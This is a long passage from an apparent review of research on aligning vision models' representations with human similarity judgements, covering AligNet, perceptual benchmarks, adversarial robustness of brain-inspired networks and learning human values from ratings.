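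All of those models date from before 2023, and a well-known hypothesis suggests a different conclusion. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as vision and language models grow, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. They suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If people have learned from the same reality, large models might come to resemble them without any special training.

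Later tests have narrowed the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways a larger model can get a higher similarity score even if its representations are no more similar. Larger models use longer vectors, and with long vectors and few test items, some common measures give unrelated representations a score well above zero. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers make a high score by chance more likely.

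The remedy is to shuffle one model's items, so that a photograph no longer lines up with its own caption, and compute the score again. Repeating this many times shows what scores chance alone produces. If $\tau$ is a score that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, and 1 is the highest possible score, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 thus becomes 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.5, but stays near 0.6 if $\tau$ is close to zero.

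Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. Before calibration, a standard measure of global similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the global scores no longer rose systematically with model size. A local measure, which counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours the two models share, kept a correlation of about 0.85. This suggests that the models' representations are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in their overall layout.

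*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that reading. It points out that the local measure depends only on which items are related, whereas the global measures also depend on how far apart the items are. When the paper compared relations alone, models converged at both scales, but the trend weakened at both when distances also had to match. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) looked for convergence in models that predict how an environment will change, and found evidence of it, though a model's architecture limited it. For several pairs of good models, a simple mapping from one model's representation to the other's preserved planning performance.

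None of these studies compares models with people. Models could become more like each other and still differ from people in the same ways, and the correlation of 0.099 suggests that the vision models of 2022 did. The dispute over distances also matters for any system that generalises from human ratings, because such a system usually weights each rated case by its similarity to the new one. Two systems may identify the same cases as neighbours but weight them very differently.

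### Changing the global structure and keeping the local structure

The simplest intervention leaves the network alone and transforms its output. The researcher learns a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that turn each image's representation $x$ into $Wx + b$, choosing them so that the transformed representations reproduce human odd-one-out choices. The method turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities. The chance that the model picks images $a$ and $b$ as the most similar pair among $i$, $j$ and $k$ is

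$$p_{ab} = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

where $S_{ab}$ is the similarity of $a$ and $b$ after the transformation. The alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}}$, is the average of $-\log p$ for the pairs that people chose. It is small when the model gives high probability to the human answers.

Minimising this loss with only a general penalty on large entries in $W$ gives what Muttenthaler and colleagues call the naive transform. It raises agreement with people but scrambles the fine detail, because the THINGS triplets mostly test broad distinctions and nothing stops the transform from discarding the rest. Their alternative, the "gLocal" (global-local) transform, minimises

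$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} + \lambda \lVert W - \bar{w} I \rVert_F^2$$

The local loss compares each ImageNet image's similarities to all the others before and after the transformation, giving most weight to its nearest neighbours. It grows as the neighbourhood changes. The last term keeps $W$ close to $\bar{w}I$, a uniform rescaling that would leave all relative distances unchanged. The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the weights of these two terms.

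The table shows results for one version of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. In the few-shot tests, it had five labelled images per class. In anomaly detection, the model is given images of one class and must then identify images of other classes. Chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100.

| Measure | Original | Naive transform | gLocal transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human odd-one-out choices (%) | 46.71 | 60.13 | 60.05 |
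| Images whose nearest neighbour survives as nearest (or nearly so) (%) | – | 12.2 | 76.3 |
| Average few-shot accuracy (%) | 67.71 | 47.62 | 69.91 |
| Average anomaly detection score | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |

The two transforms raised agreement with people by the same amount, but one lowered the model's few-shot accuracy by 20 points and the other raised it by two. This is stronger evidence than the correlations across 491 models, and it also shows that an alignment score alone cannot predict whether a change will help. A model needs both the broad structure that human judgements cover and the detail that they don't.

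The gLocal transform helped most when a model had to extend a broad category to unfamiliar members. With five examples per class, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9% on a test with 13 very broad categories, whose training and test images came from different subcategories. On the most detailed tests, such as recognising textures, two of the four CLIP models got slightly worse. For networks trained only on ImageNet, the transform improved few-shot accuracy on the tests with broad categories but had almost no effect on the other few-shot tests or on anomaly detection. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that a linear transform can only rearrange concepts the network already represents, and that ImageNet networks lack some of the concepts people use.

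They also tried replacing each human choice with an image that people had not picked. Training on these wrong answers either left the representation unchanged or made performance much worse. The benefit therefore depended on the content of the human judgements, not just on fitting a transform to triplets.

### How AligNet works

AligNet, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) describe in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (published in *Nature* in 2025), goes further and retrains the network itself. THINGS has millions of human choices but only one picture for each of its 1,854 objects. When the researchers trained networks directly on those choices, the networks overfitted, and their accuracy at learning ImageNet categories from one example nearly always fell. The researchers therefore used the choices to build a "teacher" model that predicts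 human similarity judgements, and used it to label a much larger set of photographs.

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained on images and text. The researchers fitted a linear transform to its representations, as before, but with a different target. Most triplets in THINGS have a single answer from a single person, which gives no hint of whether others would have agreed. A statistical model called VICE pools all the answers and estimates, for each triplet, the probability that a person would pick each of the three pairs. If $p^*_{s,c}$ is that probability for pair $c$ in triplet $s$, and $q_{s,c}$ is the teacher's, the loss over $n$ triplets is

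$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\sum_{c} p^*_{s,c} \log \frac{p^*_{s,c}}{q_{s,c}} \;+\; \lambda \lVert W - \bar{w} I \rVert_F^2$$

The first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only when the teacher gives each answer the same probability as people do. Suppose that people would split 50%, 30% and 20% over a knife, a table and a candelabra, and that the one participant who saw this triplet gave the most popular answer. A teacher that gives that answer 80% and the others 15% and 5% has a divergence of 0.25, while one that matches the split has zero. The earlier method, which scores the teacher on the single recorded answer, would give the overconfident teacher the lower loss, 0.22 against 0.69.

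Fitting the transform raised the teacher's agreement with human choices on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a ceiling of about 66.7%. The researchers then ran the ImageNet training photographs through the teacher and clustered them by their transformed representations. They drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probability the teacher gave each of the three pairs.

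Finally, they trained other networks, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. With $t_{s,c}$ for the teacher's probability and $u_{s,c}$ for the student's, the loss over a batch of $B$ triplets is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\sum_{c} t_{s,c} \log \frac{t_{s,c}}{u_{s,c}} \;+\; \lambda \lVert \theta^* - \theta^\dagger \rVert_2^2$$

$\theta^*$ is the student's weights before this training, and $\theta^\dagger$ is its current weights. The second term penalises large changes from the starting weights. Like the local loss in the gLocal transform, it protects the detail the network has already learned.

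Every step after the teacher's transform is a form of knowledge distillation. No person judged the ten million triplets, so the students learned human similarity structure only as far as the teacher had captured it from 1,854 objects and extended it correctly to ImageNet's much larger range of photographs.

### Agreement with people after training

To test this on new human data, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected Levels, a dataset of odd-one-out judgements from 473 people on three types of image triplet. Coarse triplets show images from three different categories, fine triplets show three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model scores a point when it picks the same image as the majority. The table gives the range over seven student networks.

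| Type of triplet | Before training (%) | After training by an unaligned teacher (%) | After AligNet (%) | Agreement among people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35.5–57.4 | 49.4–58.8 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine | 40.8–62.9 | 55.3–59.8 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Class-boundary | 70.4–93.7 | 88.5–93.2 | 93.1–94.2 | 89.2 |

The networks' scores changed most on the coarse triplets. Before training, the worst networks scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Afterwards, all seven exceeded the human score. That score measures how often one person agrees with the majority of the others, so a network that has learned the average view can exceed it without understanding the categories better than people do.

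Before AligNet training, the networks were good at class boundaries, as one would expect from training that separates categories. But most were also poor at fine distinctions within a category, so their local structure was less human-like than the contrast between local and global structure suggests. AligNet helped less with these fine distinctions, and DINOv1 did not improve on the fine triplets at all.

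Larger size alone again brought no advantage. Of three ImageNet classifiers that differed only in size, the smallest agreed best with people on coarse triplets before AligNet training and the largest agreed worst. After AligNet training, the order reversed. The larger networks may already have had the capacity for human-like structure but lacked a training objective that encouraged it.

The researchers also tested two general-purpose models by showing them the images and asking for the odd one out. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority on 61.3% of coarse triplets, close to the 61.9% for people, while the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash matched it on 55.0%. Without special training in similarity, a strong multimodal model from 2025 thus did about as well as an individual participant, although the AligNet students still did better. The comparison between Gemini and the students is loose, since it uses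 Gemini's stated answers but the students' internal representations.

AligNet also made the networks' uncertainty more like people's. Participants took longer over harder choices, with a median of 2.0 seconds for class-boundary triplets and 3.3 seconds for coarse ones. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from between about 0 and 0.18 before training to between about 0.4 and 0.5 after it. This may be as useful for safety as the gain in accuracy, because a system that is uncertain where people are is easier to supervise than one that is confidently wrong.

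AligNet training generally moved the networks' representations of images from the same broad category closer together and those from different categories further apart. Before the training, ViT-B, one of the ImageNet classifiers, represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background, much like the invented model in the worked example on measuring likeness. Afterwards, it grouped lizards with other animals.

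### Learning from one example and coping with new data

The practical tests compared simple classifiers trained on each network's representation before and after AligNet. With one labelled image per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons across four networks and ten datasets. Some gains were large, such as a 2.7-fold rise in DINOv2's accuracy on cat and dog breeds.

BREEDS is a set of four benchmarks that test distribution shift. For example, a model might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. Every network improved on all four benchmarks, including the teacher when the researchers trained it as a student on its own judgements. The researchers take this as a sign that the human part of the data matters here, because the teacher had no stronger model to learn from.

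A network that has just learned to group objects as people do should score well on BREEDS, because the benchmark takes its broad categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy that people designed. This success is useful to anyone who wants a system to use human categories, but it is not independent evidence that human-like structure helps with tasks in general.

After AligNet, all the networks in the main comparison were more accurate on ImageNet-A's natural adversarial images, by up to 9.5 percentage points. The original training still made far more difference. An ordinary ImageNet classifier got 15.2% of these images right after AligNet, while in published results a network of the same size trained on images and captions got 50.0% without any human similarity judgements. Because these are natural photographs, the gain is little evidence of robustness to images that an attacker has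 altered on purpose.

### How much of the gain comes from human judgements

Besides human similarity structure, AligNet gave the student models extra training on well-chosen triplets and a teacher, SigLIP, that had been trained on far more varied data than some of them had. To separate these effects, the researchers built a control called UnaligNet. It follows the same procedure but skips fitting the teacher to human choices, so it uses no human similarity data.

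A little over half of the students' improvement in agreement with people on coarse triplets came from the human data. Average agreement across the seven students was 44.5% before training, 54.7% after distillation from the unaligned teacher and 67.5% after AligNet. On THINGS, the human data accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. For DINOv2, learning from the unaligned teacher lowered agreement on coarse triplets from 57.4% to 49.4%.

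The researchers also looked for pairs of images from the same category whose similarity differed most between the two versions of ViT-B. They asked 49 people to rate how alike the contents were while ignoring superficial features. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet version's similarities and at −0.12 with the control's. The control seemed to separate images by features such as colour or style, putting a black-and-white photograph of an object far from a colour one.

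When learning from one example, however, AligNet beat UnaligNet in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than that between AligNet and the original networks. The researchers conclude that the few-shot gains come "in large part" from the teacher and the method of distillation. The 32 successes out of 40 therefore overstate what human judgements contribute, because they come from comparing a network that learned from SigLIP with one that did not.

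Random triplets worked consistently and substantially worse than triplets drawn from the clusters. Triplets drawn using ImageNet's labels worked just as well as the cluster-based ones. Part of the benefit may therefore come from showing a network two related images and one unrelated image, no matter who or what decides which are related.

The supplement reports the UnaligNet comparison for agreement with people and for one-shot learning, but not for BREEDS or ImageNet-A. The claim that human-like structure made these networks more robust is therefore based on comparisons with the original networks, and some of the gain in robustness could have come from SigLIP. Running the UnaligNet control on those two tests would be the most useful next step, since the control networks already exist.

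### Tasks that did not improve

AligNet did not improve one-shot accuracy in eight of the 40 comparisons. On corrupted photographs, such as noisy or blurred ones, and on artistic renditions, the networks improved slightly on average, but the SigLIP models got slightly worse. The researchers explain that their method gives a network clearer concepts, which does not help when damage to the image causes the mistake. In another test, the networks judged which of two distorted image patches looked more like the original. Most improved a little, but DINOv1 got worse at judging some distortions.

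Stronger networks also gained less from AligNet. SigLIP2, a successor to SigLIP, performed better to begin with. AligNet still improved its results in most tests of few-shot learning and of shifts between subcategories, but had a negligible or harmful effect on the ImageNet variants that test robustness. If that pattern continues, results from the networks of 2021 to 2024 may overstate how much the method would help current ones.

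The benefits also depend on the kind of human judgement used. In THINGS, people compare different objects, so their judgements mostly convey which categories belong together. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) instead trained models on judgements of overall visual similarity, which also reflect the layout of a scene, the position of its subject and the angle of the camera. Their models improved at counting objects, estimating depth, dividing an image into regions and finding images of the same object. A network can therefore be human-like in different ways, and we should not expect training for one to bring the benefits of another.

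### Where leading models still see differently from people

The networks in these experiments are image encoders, which turn a picture into a representation. Current general-purpose models, which answer questions about pictures, are much more capable, but perception remains a weak point. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. At least three of four people had solved the first question in each family.

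The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also asked how often a model would get all four variants in a family right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% by that stricter standard, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The two largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Another AI model assigned these causes, but a second one, from a different company, found almost the same share of perceptual errors. Only 58% of the questions included pictures, so questions with pictures accounted for a disproportionate share of the failures.

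More reasoning did not help much on visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on the 16-answer standard fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones. A model can work through a sum in steps, but it apparently cannot use reasoning to recover what its representation of a picture leaves out.

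People and models also tended to struggle with different types of question, with a correlation of −0.64 between their accuracies across 19 types. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. The researchers had picked questions that at least one model failed, so the figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks. But that selection does not explain why people tended to do worse on the types that models found easier.

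Other recent benchmarks differ on how much models' failures overlap. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, 53% of 8,573 failed first attempts were perceptual. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed the same 16% of 2,876 perception questions on all three runs, before the researchers added the stronger GPT-6 Astra. But *HumanVQA* (2026) found that failures varied from model to model. Of its 518 questions that people find easy, all eleven strong models solved 261, and there were only two that nine or more models failed.

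When models fail together, checking one model's answer against another's offers little protection. This is a practical problem with models becoming more like each other without becoming more like people. It is less clear that AligNet would help, since it teaches a network which kinds of object belong together, while most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* concern the position and number of objects. Judgements of layout and position, like those that Sundaram and colleagues used, are closer to what the leading models get wrong.

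## Robustness to images altered by an attacker

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered to make a model get it wrong, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. A network can resist such attacks without being good at recognising unusual photographs, such as the natural adversarial images on which AligNet improved accuracy, and vice versa. For instance, *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) reports that networks trained to resist attacks do extremely poorly on images with added fog or altered contrast.

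### Why attacks are harder to withstand than odd photographs

Researchers choose a set of odd photographs in advance, so a model's score depends on how often it happens to fail. An attacker goes looking for a failure. Starting from a photograph $x$ with the correct label $y$, the attacker searches for the small change $\delta$ that makes the model most wrong:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta,\ y)$$

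The model's loss, $L$, grows as its answer gets worse. The attacker's budget, $\epsilon$, limits the size of the change, $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$. Most studies use $p = \infty$, which measures the largest change to any single colour value. These values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move each one by up to four steps. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly after the attack.

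Changes chosen by an attacker can affect a model far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose a model adds up the 150,528 colour values of a photograph, scaled to run from 0 to 1, with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 on each. Random noise that moves every value up or down by one step (1/255) typically shifts the total by about 0.015, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose each direction so that all the changes add up, shifting the total by 5.9, nearly 400 times as much. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave enough like one over such small distances for the same method to work.

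Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a common way to run this search. It calculates how the loss changes with each colour value (the gradient), takes a small step in the most damaging direction, and repeats, staying within the budget. The standard defence, adversarial training, uses the same search to produce altered images and adds them to the training data.

A test of this kind can make a weak model look strong. If a model's gradients give no useful directions, PGD fails to find damaging changes even though they exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) calls this gradient masking, and warns that defences relying on it exploit weaknesses in some attacks without eliminating adversarial examples. AutoAttack, now the usual test, therefore combines three attacks that follow gradients with a fourth, Square Attack, that uses only the model's outputs. Even so, measured robust accuracy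 is only an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it.

### Networks modelled on the visual cortex

The early evidence that brain-like networks resist attacks came from studies of animals. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed mice 5,100 greyscale images and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They used a predictive model to remove noise from the recordings and computed how similarly the mice's neurons responded to each pair of images. They then trained an image classifier with an extra term in its objective:

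$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{i \ne j} \left(\operatorname{artanh} S^{\text{network}}_{ij} - \operatorname{artanh} S^{\text{mouse}}_{ij}\right)^2$$

$S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of images $i$ and $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the extra term. Artanh stretches the scale near −1 and 1. The term penalises the network when its similarity table differs from the mice's. AligNet later used a similar approach with human judgements.

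The trained network classified noisy images much better than an ordinary network, getting about 50% correct at the highest noise level against about 20%. The gain against attackers was smaller. Li and colleagues measured the smallest change that fooled each network, and the median rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034, still less than one brightness step in 255. Training with a shuffled version of the mouse similarity table raised the median to 0.003, so about half the gain did not depend on what the mice saw as similar. Adversarial training raised it to 0.029.

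Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that the table of image similarities from the mouse experiment correlated at 0.83 with one computed directly from the images' pixels. They replaced the mouse table with a simplified pixel table, in which each pair of images counted as alike, opposite or unrelated, and obtained the same improvement against random noise and an attack called the Boundary Attack. Neither table helped against another attack, SimBA. None of these tests used the network's gradients, so the equivalence might not hold under PGD, which does. Still, a table of pixel similarities contains nothing specific to brains, so the mouse experiment is weak evidence that likeness to a brain caused the improvement.

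Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, built networks called VOneNets that begin with a fixed simulation of the primate primary visual cortex. This block filters the image for edges and stripes of various widths and orientations, applies functions modelled on two kinds of cell, and adds random noise like that of real neurons. An ordinary network then processes the result. On a benchmark that combined attacks with common corruptions such as blur, VOneNets beat the networks they were based on by 18% and the best existing methods by 3%. These two figures do not measure resistance to attackers separately.

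In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) trained networks to match their recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of six macaques. Activity in this area, near the end of the visual pathway, closely predicts which objects primates recognise. Networks that matched the recordings more closely behaved more like people and were more resistant to attacks. These gains extended to images of a different style but not to kinds of object missing from the recordings. This severely limits the method as a defence, because an attacker could choose one of those objects.

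The best-controlled evidence comes from networks trained to match human brain activity. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks that earlier work had each trained to match one of seven areas along the human visual pathway. Networks matched to later areas resisted PGD better than those matched to earlier areas, and better than control networks trained on random signals or on brain responses paired with the wrong images. The content of the brain data therefore seems to have mattered. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) reports such gains from using human EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp.

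Shao and colleagues then investigated why matching the brain helps. The more robust networks relied more on coarse features and on a middle band of detail that people need to recognise objects. Although reliance on this middle band had a correlation of 0.98 with robustness across networks, training networks directly to use the band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Training networks to use coarse features helped only modestly, even though it changed what they relied on far more than matching the brain had.

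The robustness gained by copying neurons may also be limited. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly small, deliberately chosen changes to an image affect individual sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. As the title suggests, adversarially trained networks may already be as stable as these sites. If so, the stability of human perception depends on more than the responses of single neurons, and a network that copied those responses perfectly might be little more robust than one given adversarial training, the standard defence.

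### Whether more human-like models are more secure

The experiments above changed a few networks at a time, but Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for the same link across 118 existing models. They took each model's scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library for comparing vision models with biological vision, and attacked the models with AutoAttack at budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. These budgets are small compared with the 4/255 often used in tests on ImageNet photographs, but larger ones would have reduced many models' accuracy to zero and made those models impossible to compare.

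The benchmarks fall into three groups. Neural benchmarks compare a model's activity with recordings from the visual cortex of primates. Behavioural benchmarks compare its answers and mistakes with people's. Engineering benchmarks mostly measure plain accuracy on distorted or unusual images. Hoak and colleagues averaged each model's scores within each group, then calculated how much of the variation in robust accuracy each group's average could explain.

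Neural scores explained up to 13% of the variation and engineering scores up to 27%. Behavioural scores explained 7.1% at the weakest attack and had no statistically significant relation to robustness at the other two. A later version of the study, with 144 models and 105 benchmarks, found weaker links:

| Average score | First version, highest value (%) | Later version, 0.25/255 (%) | Later version, 0.5/255 (%) | Later version, 1/255 (%) |
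|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13 | 9.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Behavioural | 7.1 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Engineering | 27 | 19.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

None of the values in the last column is statistically significant. Some of the models are again closely related: the first version includes nine variants of a single network, ReAlnet. The best predictor is the group that has the least to do with human likeness. Models that are more accurate on odd images also tend to resist very weak attacks better, but this relation has almost disappeared at an attack strength of 1/255, as one would expect if the two are separate properties.

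On many behavioural benchmarks, models that made more human-like mistakes tended to be less robust to the two stronger attacks. Human likeness itself may not be the cause. Large models trained on varied data may do well on behavioural tests without any protection against attackers, while adversarial training protects a model but somewhat reduces its accuracy on ordinary images.

The links may be weak partly because most benchmarks use images that no attacker has altered. A conference abstract, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, describes models that predicted people's brain responses to new photographs well. When the researchers altered the photographs by at most 3/255, too little for a person to notice, the predictions often changed dramatically.

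### What the texture and shape benchmarks measure

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did. The benchmarks that Hoak and colleagues discuss measure two different things, and neither is a preference for texture. The first version of their paper misleadingly describes the best ones as measuring "selectivity towards texture", and concludes that robustness is associated with a model's preference for texture over shape.

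Two of the benchmarks compare a model's activity with the responses of neurons in early visual areas to images of natural textures. A high score means that the model's activity can predict those responses, not that the model uses texture to identify objects.

The others use images in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The benchmarks measure how often a model answers by shape ("cat"). People mostly answer by shape, so the positive correlation means that robust models are more like people in this respect. In the later version, Hoak and colleagues likewise associate robustness with relying on shape and with processing texture as biological vision does.

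They recommend making models more robust by training them to do better on these benchmarks, but the correlations do not establish that this would work. Some of the models had undergone adversarial training, which may itself make a network rely more on shape. If so, the shape scores would be a result of the defence and not a cause of robustness. The experiment on bands of detail by Shao and colleagues is another reason for caution, because training other networks directly for a feature of robust networks did not make them robust.

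### The missing VOneNets

Hoak and colleagues had to leave out all seven VOneNets in the library because AutoAttack could not run on them, which they attribute to altered or masked gradients. They suggest that the 2020 study may have overestimated how robust these networks are. Their survey therefore doesn't cover the models most deliberately built to resemble a visual cortex.

A test that cannot run makes the original result harder to trust, although it does not show that the network is weak. The simulated cortex adds random noise, which can hide the direction an attacker needs. Dapello, Marques and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They found that the noise contributed substantially to the resistance, but that a large share remained when they switched the noise off during the attack only. Such gradient masking can still be hard to spot. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience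 to Gradient Attacks* (2024), adding a trained block in front of an existing classifier made it look unusually resistant through gradient masking, although the block had none of the components that normally cause it.

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, retested the simulated cortex in a small network that sorts images into ten categories. They note that the 2020 comparison with adversarial training used attacks at a sixteenth of the standard strength. At the standard strength of 8/255, PGD attacks reduced the VOne network's accuracy to 9.5%, compared with 31.5% for an adversarially trained network and 0% for an ordinary one.

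AutoAttack should be the harder test, but it left the VOne network with a surprisingly high 27.6% accuracy. The random noise probably interfered with the attack, so the PGD figure is more reliable, and even the usual test can mislead on networks of this kind. Su and Kempe conclude that the protection is real but slight, so the 2020 finding holds only in a weaker form. They also replaced the simulated cortex with simple random noise and a standard mathematical transform built from wavelets, neither of which used data from monkeys. The best version gave more protection than the VOne network under PGD, keeping 24.8% accuracy, but it was less accurate on unaltered images, at 46.1% against 58.7%.

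### Whether robust models see categories as people do

Robustness may make a network more human-like, even if human likeness does little for robustness. A network that is unaffected by changes people cannot see is like them in at least that respect. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that give this idea some support. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) optimised images to change the answers of adversarially trained networks, and found that the images also changed what people saw. In a 2020 study using small images, when a robust and an ordinary network gave different answers for a picture, people tended to agree with the robust one.

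Recordings from monkeys are less encouraging. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with activity in two areas of macaque visual cortex. The networks were no more similar to the brain than ordinary networks were, although adversarial training had made them much less similar to the ordinary ones.

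Reznik and colleagues set robust networks against each other. They took four classifiers that rank among the most resistant to attacks on ImageNet photographs, and searched for images that two of them would confidently place in different categories. An image generator called BigGAN produced the candidates. If the first network was to answer $A$ and the second $B$, the search adjusted the generator's input to make

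$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x)$$

as small as possible, where $f_1(A \mid x)$ is the probability that the first network gives to $A$ for image $x$. The sum approaches zero only when both networks are nearly certain of their different answers. There were eight categories, including lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship, which make 56 ordered pairs. For each pair of categories and each of the six pairs of networks, the researchers kept the three images with the most confident disagreement, or 1,008 in all.

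Sixty participants then each chose between the two categories for 168 images, so that ten people judged every image. The majority choice of the other nine predicted a participant's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time. The networks, each tested on the images made with it, predicted participants' choices only 48.6–51.3% of the time, and chance is 50%. Disagreement among participants does not explain the low figures, because the networks still scored 45.3–54.5% on images about which all ten people agreed.

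The researchers chose only images on which the two networks being compared gave opposite answers, so each person's choice matched exactly one of them. The networks' average therefore had to be 50%, even if all four almost always agreed with people about ordinary photographs. The figures do show that none of the four was clearly more human-like than the others. Reznik and colleagues checked that the method could have revealed such a network by simulating participants whose choices followed one network's probabilities. That network scored 85.5–87.9%.

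Seventeen other robust models that had played no part in making the images matched an individual participant's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. This is better evidence of a general gap, because nobody had designed the images to make these particular models disagree. The size of the gap on ordinary photographs is still unknown, since all the images came from disagreements between robust networks. Among the 17 models, the more robust ones did not match people's choices more often, though a sample this small could reveal only a strong relation.

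The study included no ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training makes a network more or less human-like. Its results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues, because a network and a person may agree about which changes make an image look more like a dog but disagree about how much change it takes before it counts as one. Adversarial training only requires a network's answers to stay the same within a small distance of the training photographs. Reznik and colleagues point out that it gives no direct guidance about where the boundaries between categories should lie further away, where they found many of the disagreements with people. They suggest using classifiers that learn what images of each category look like, instead of only how to tell the categories apart. Such classifiers predicted human choices better in earlier tests on small images, but nobody has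 yet shown that they have more human-like boundaries on ImageNet's thousand categories.

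## Learning what a person values from ratings and from behaviour

People cannot write down everything they value, so a system that acts on their behalf has to infer much of it. It can learn from people's ratings of particular actions, or it can infer their goals from their behaviour. With either method, its inferences about new cases depend on how it represents the world.

### From a few ratings to many predictions

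*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) describes a robot assistant whose user scores each of its actions. If the robot is penalised for stealing candy, it should also learn to avoid other actions that the user would consider harmful, without having to try them. Learning while doing little damage is called safe exploration. The reasoning resembles the channel argument about few-shot learning, but here the student's mistakes are actions that can hurt someone.

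In their theory, the agent's representation is a kernel, a fixed table giving the similarity of every pair of actions. The agent predicts ratings by Gaussian process regression, a standard method that expects similar items to have similar values. If $y$ lists the ratings received so far, $K$ holds the similarities among the rated actions, and $k_*$ holds the similarities between a new action and each rated one, the predicted rating is

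$$\hat{y} = k_*^\top K^{-1} y$$

The term $k_*$ gives more weight to rated actions that resemble the new one. The term $K^{-1}$ corrects for overlap, so that two nearly identical rated actions together count for little more than one.

The simplest case has two rated actions, both equally similar to the new one. Let $c_p$ be the similarity between the rated actions and $c_g$ their similarity to the new action, and set the variance, each action's similarity to itself, at 1. The formula becomes

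$$\hat{y} = \frac{c_g\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1 + c_p}$$

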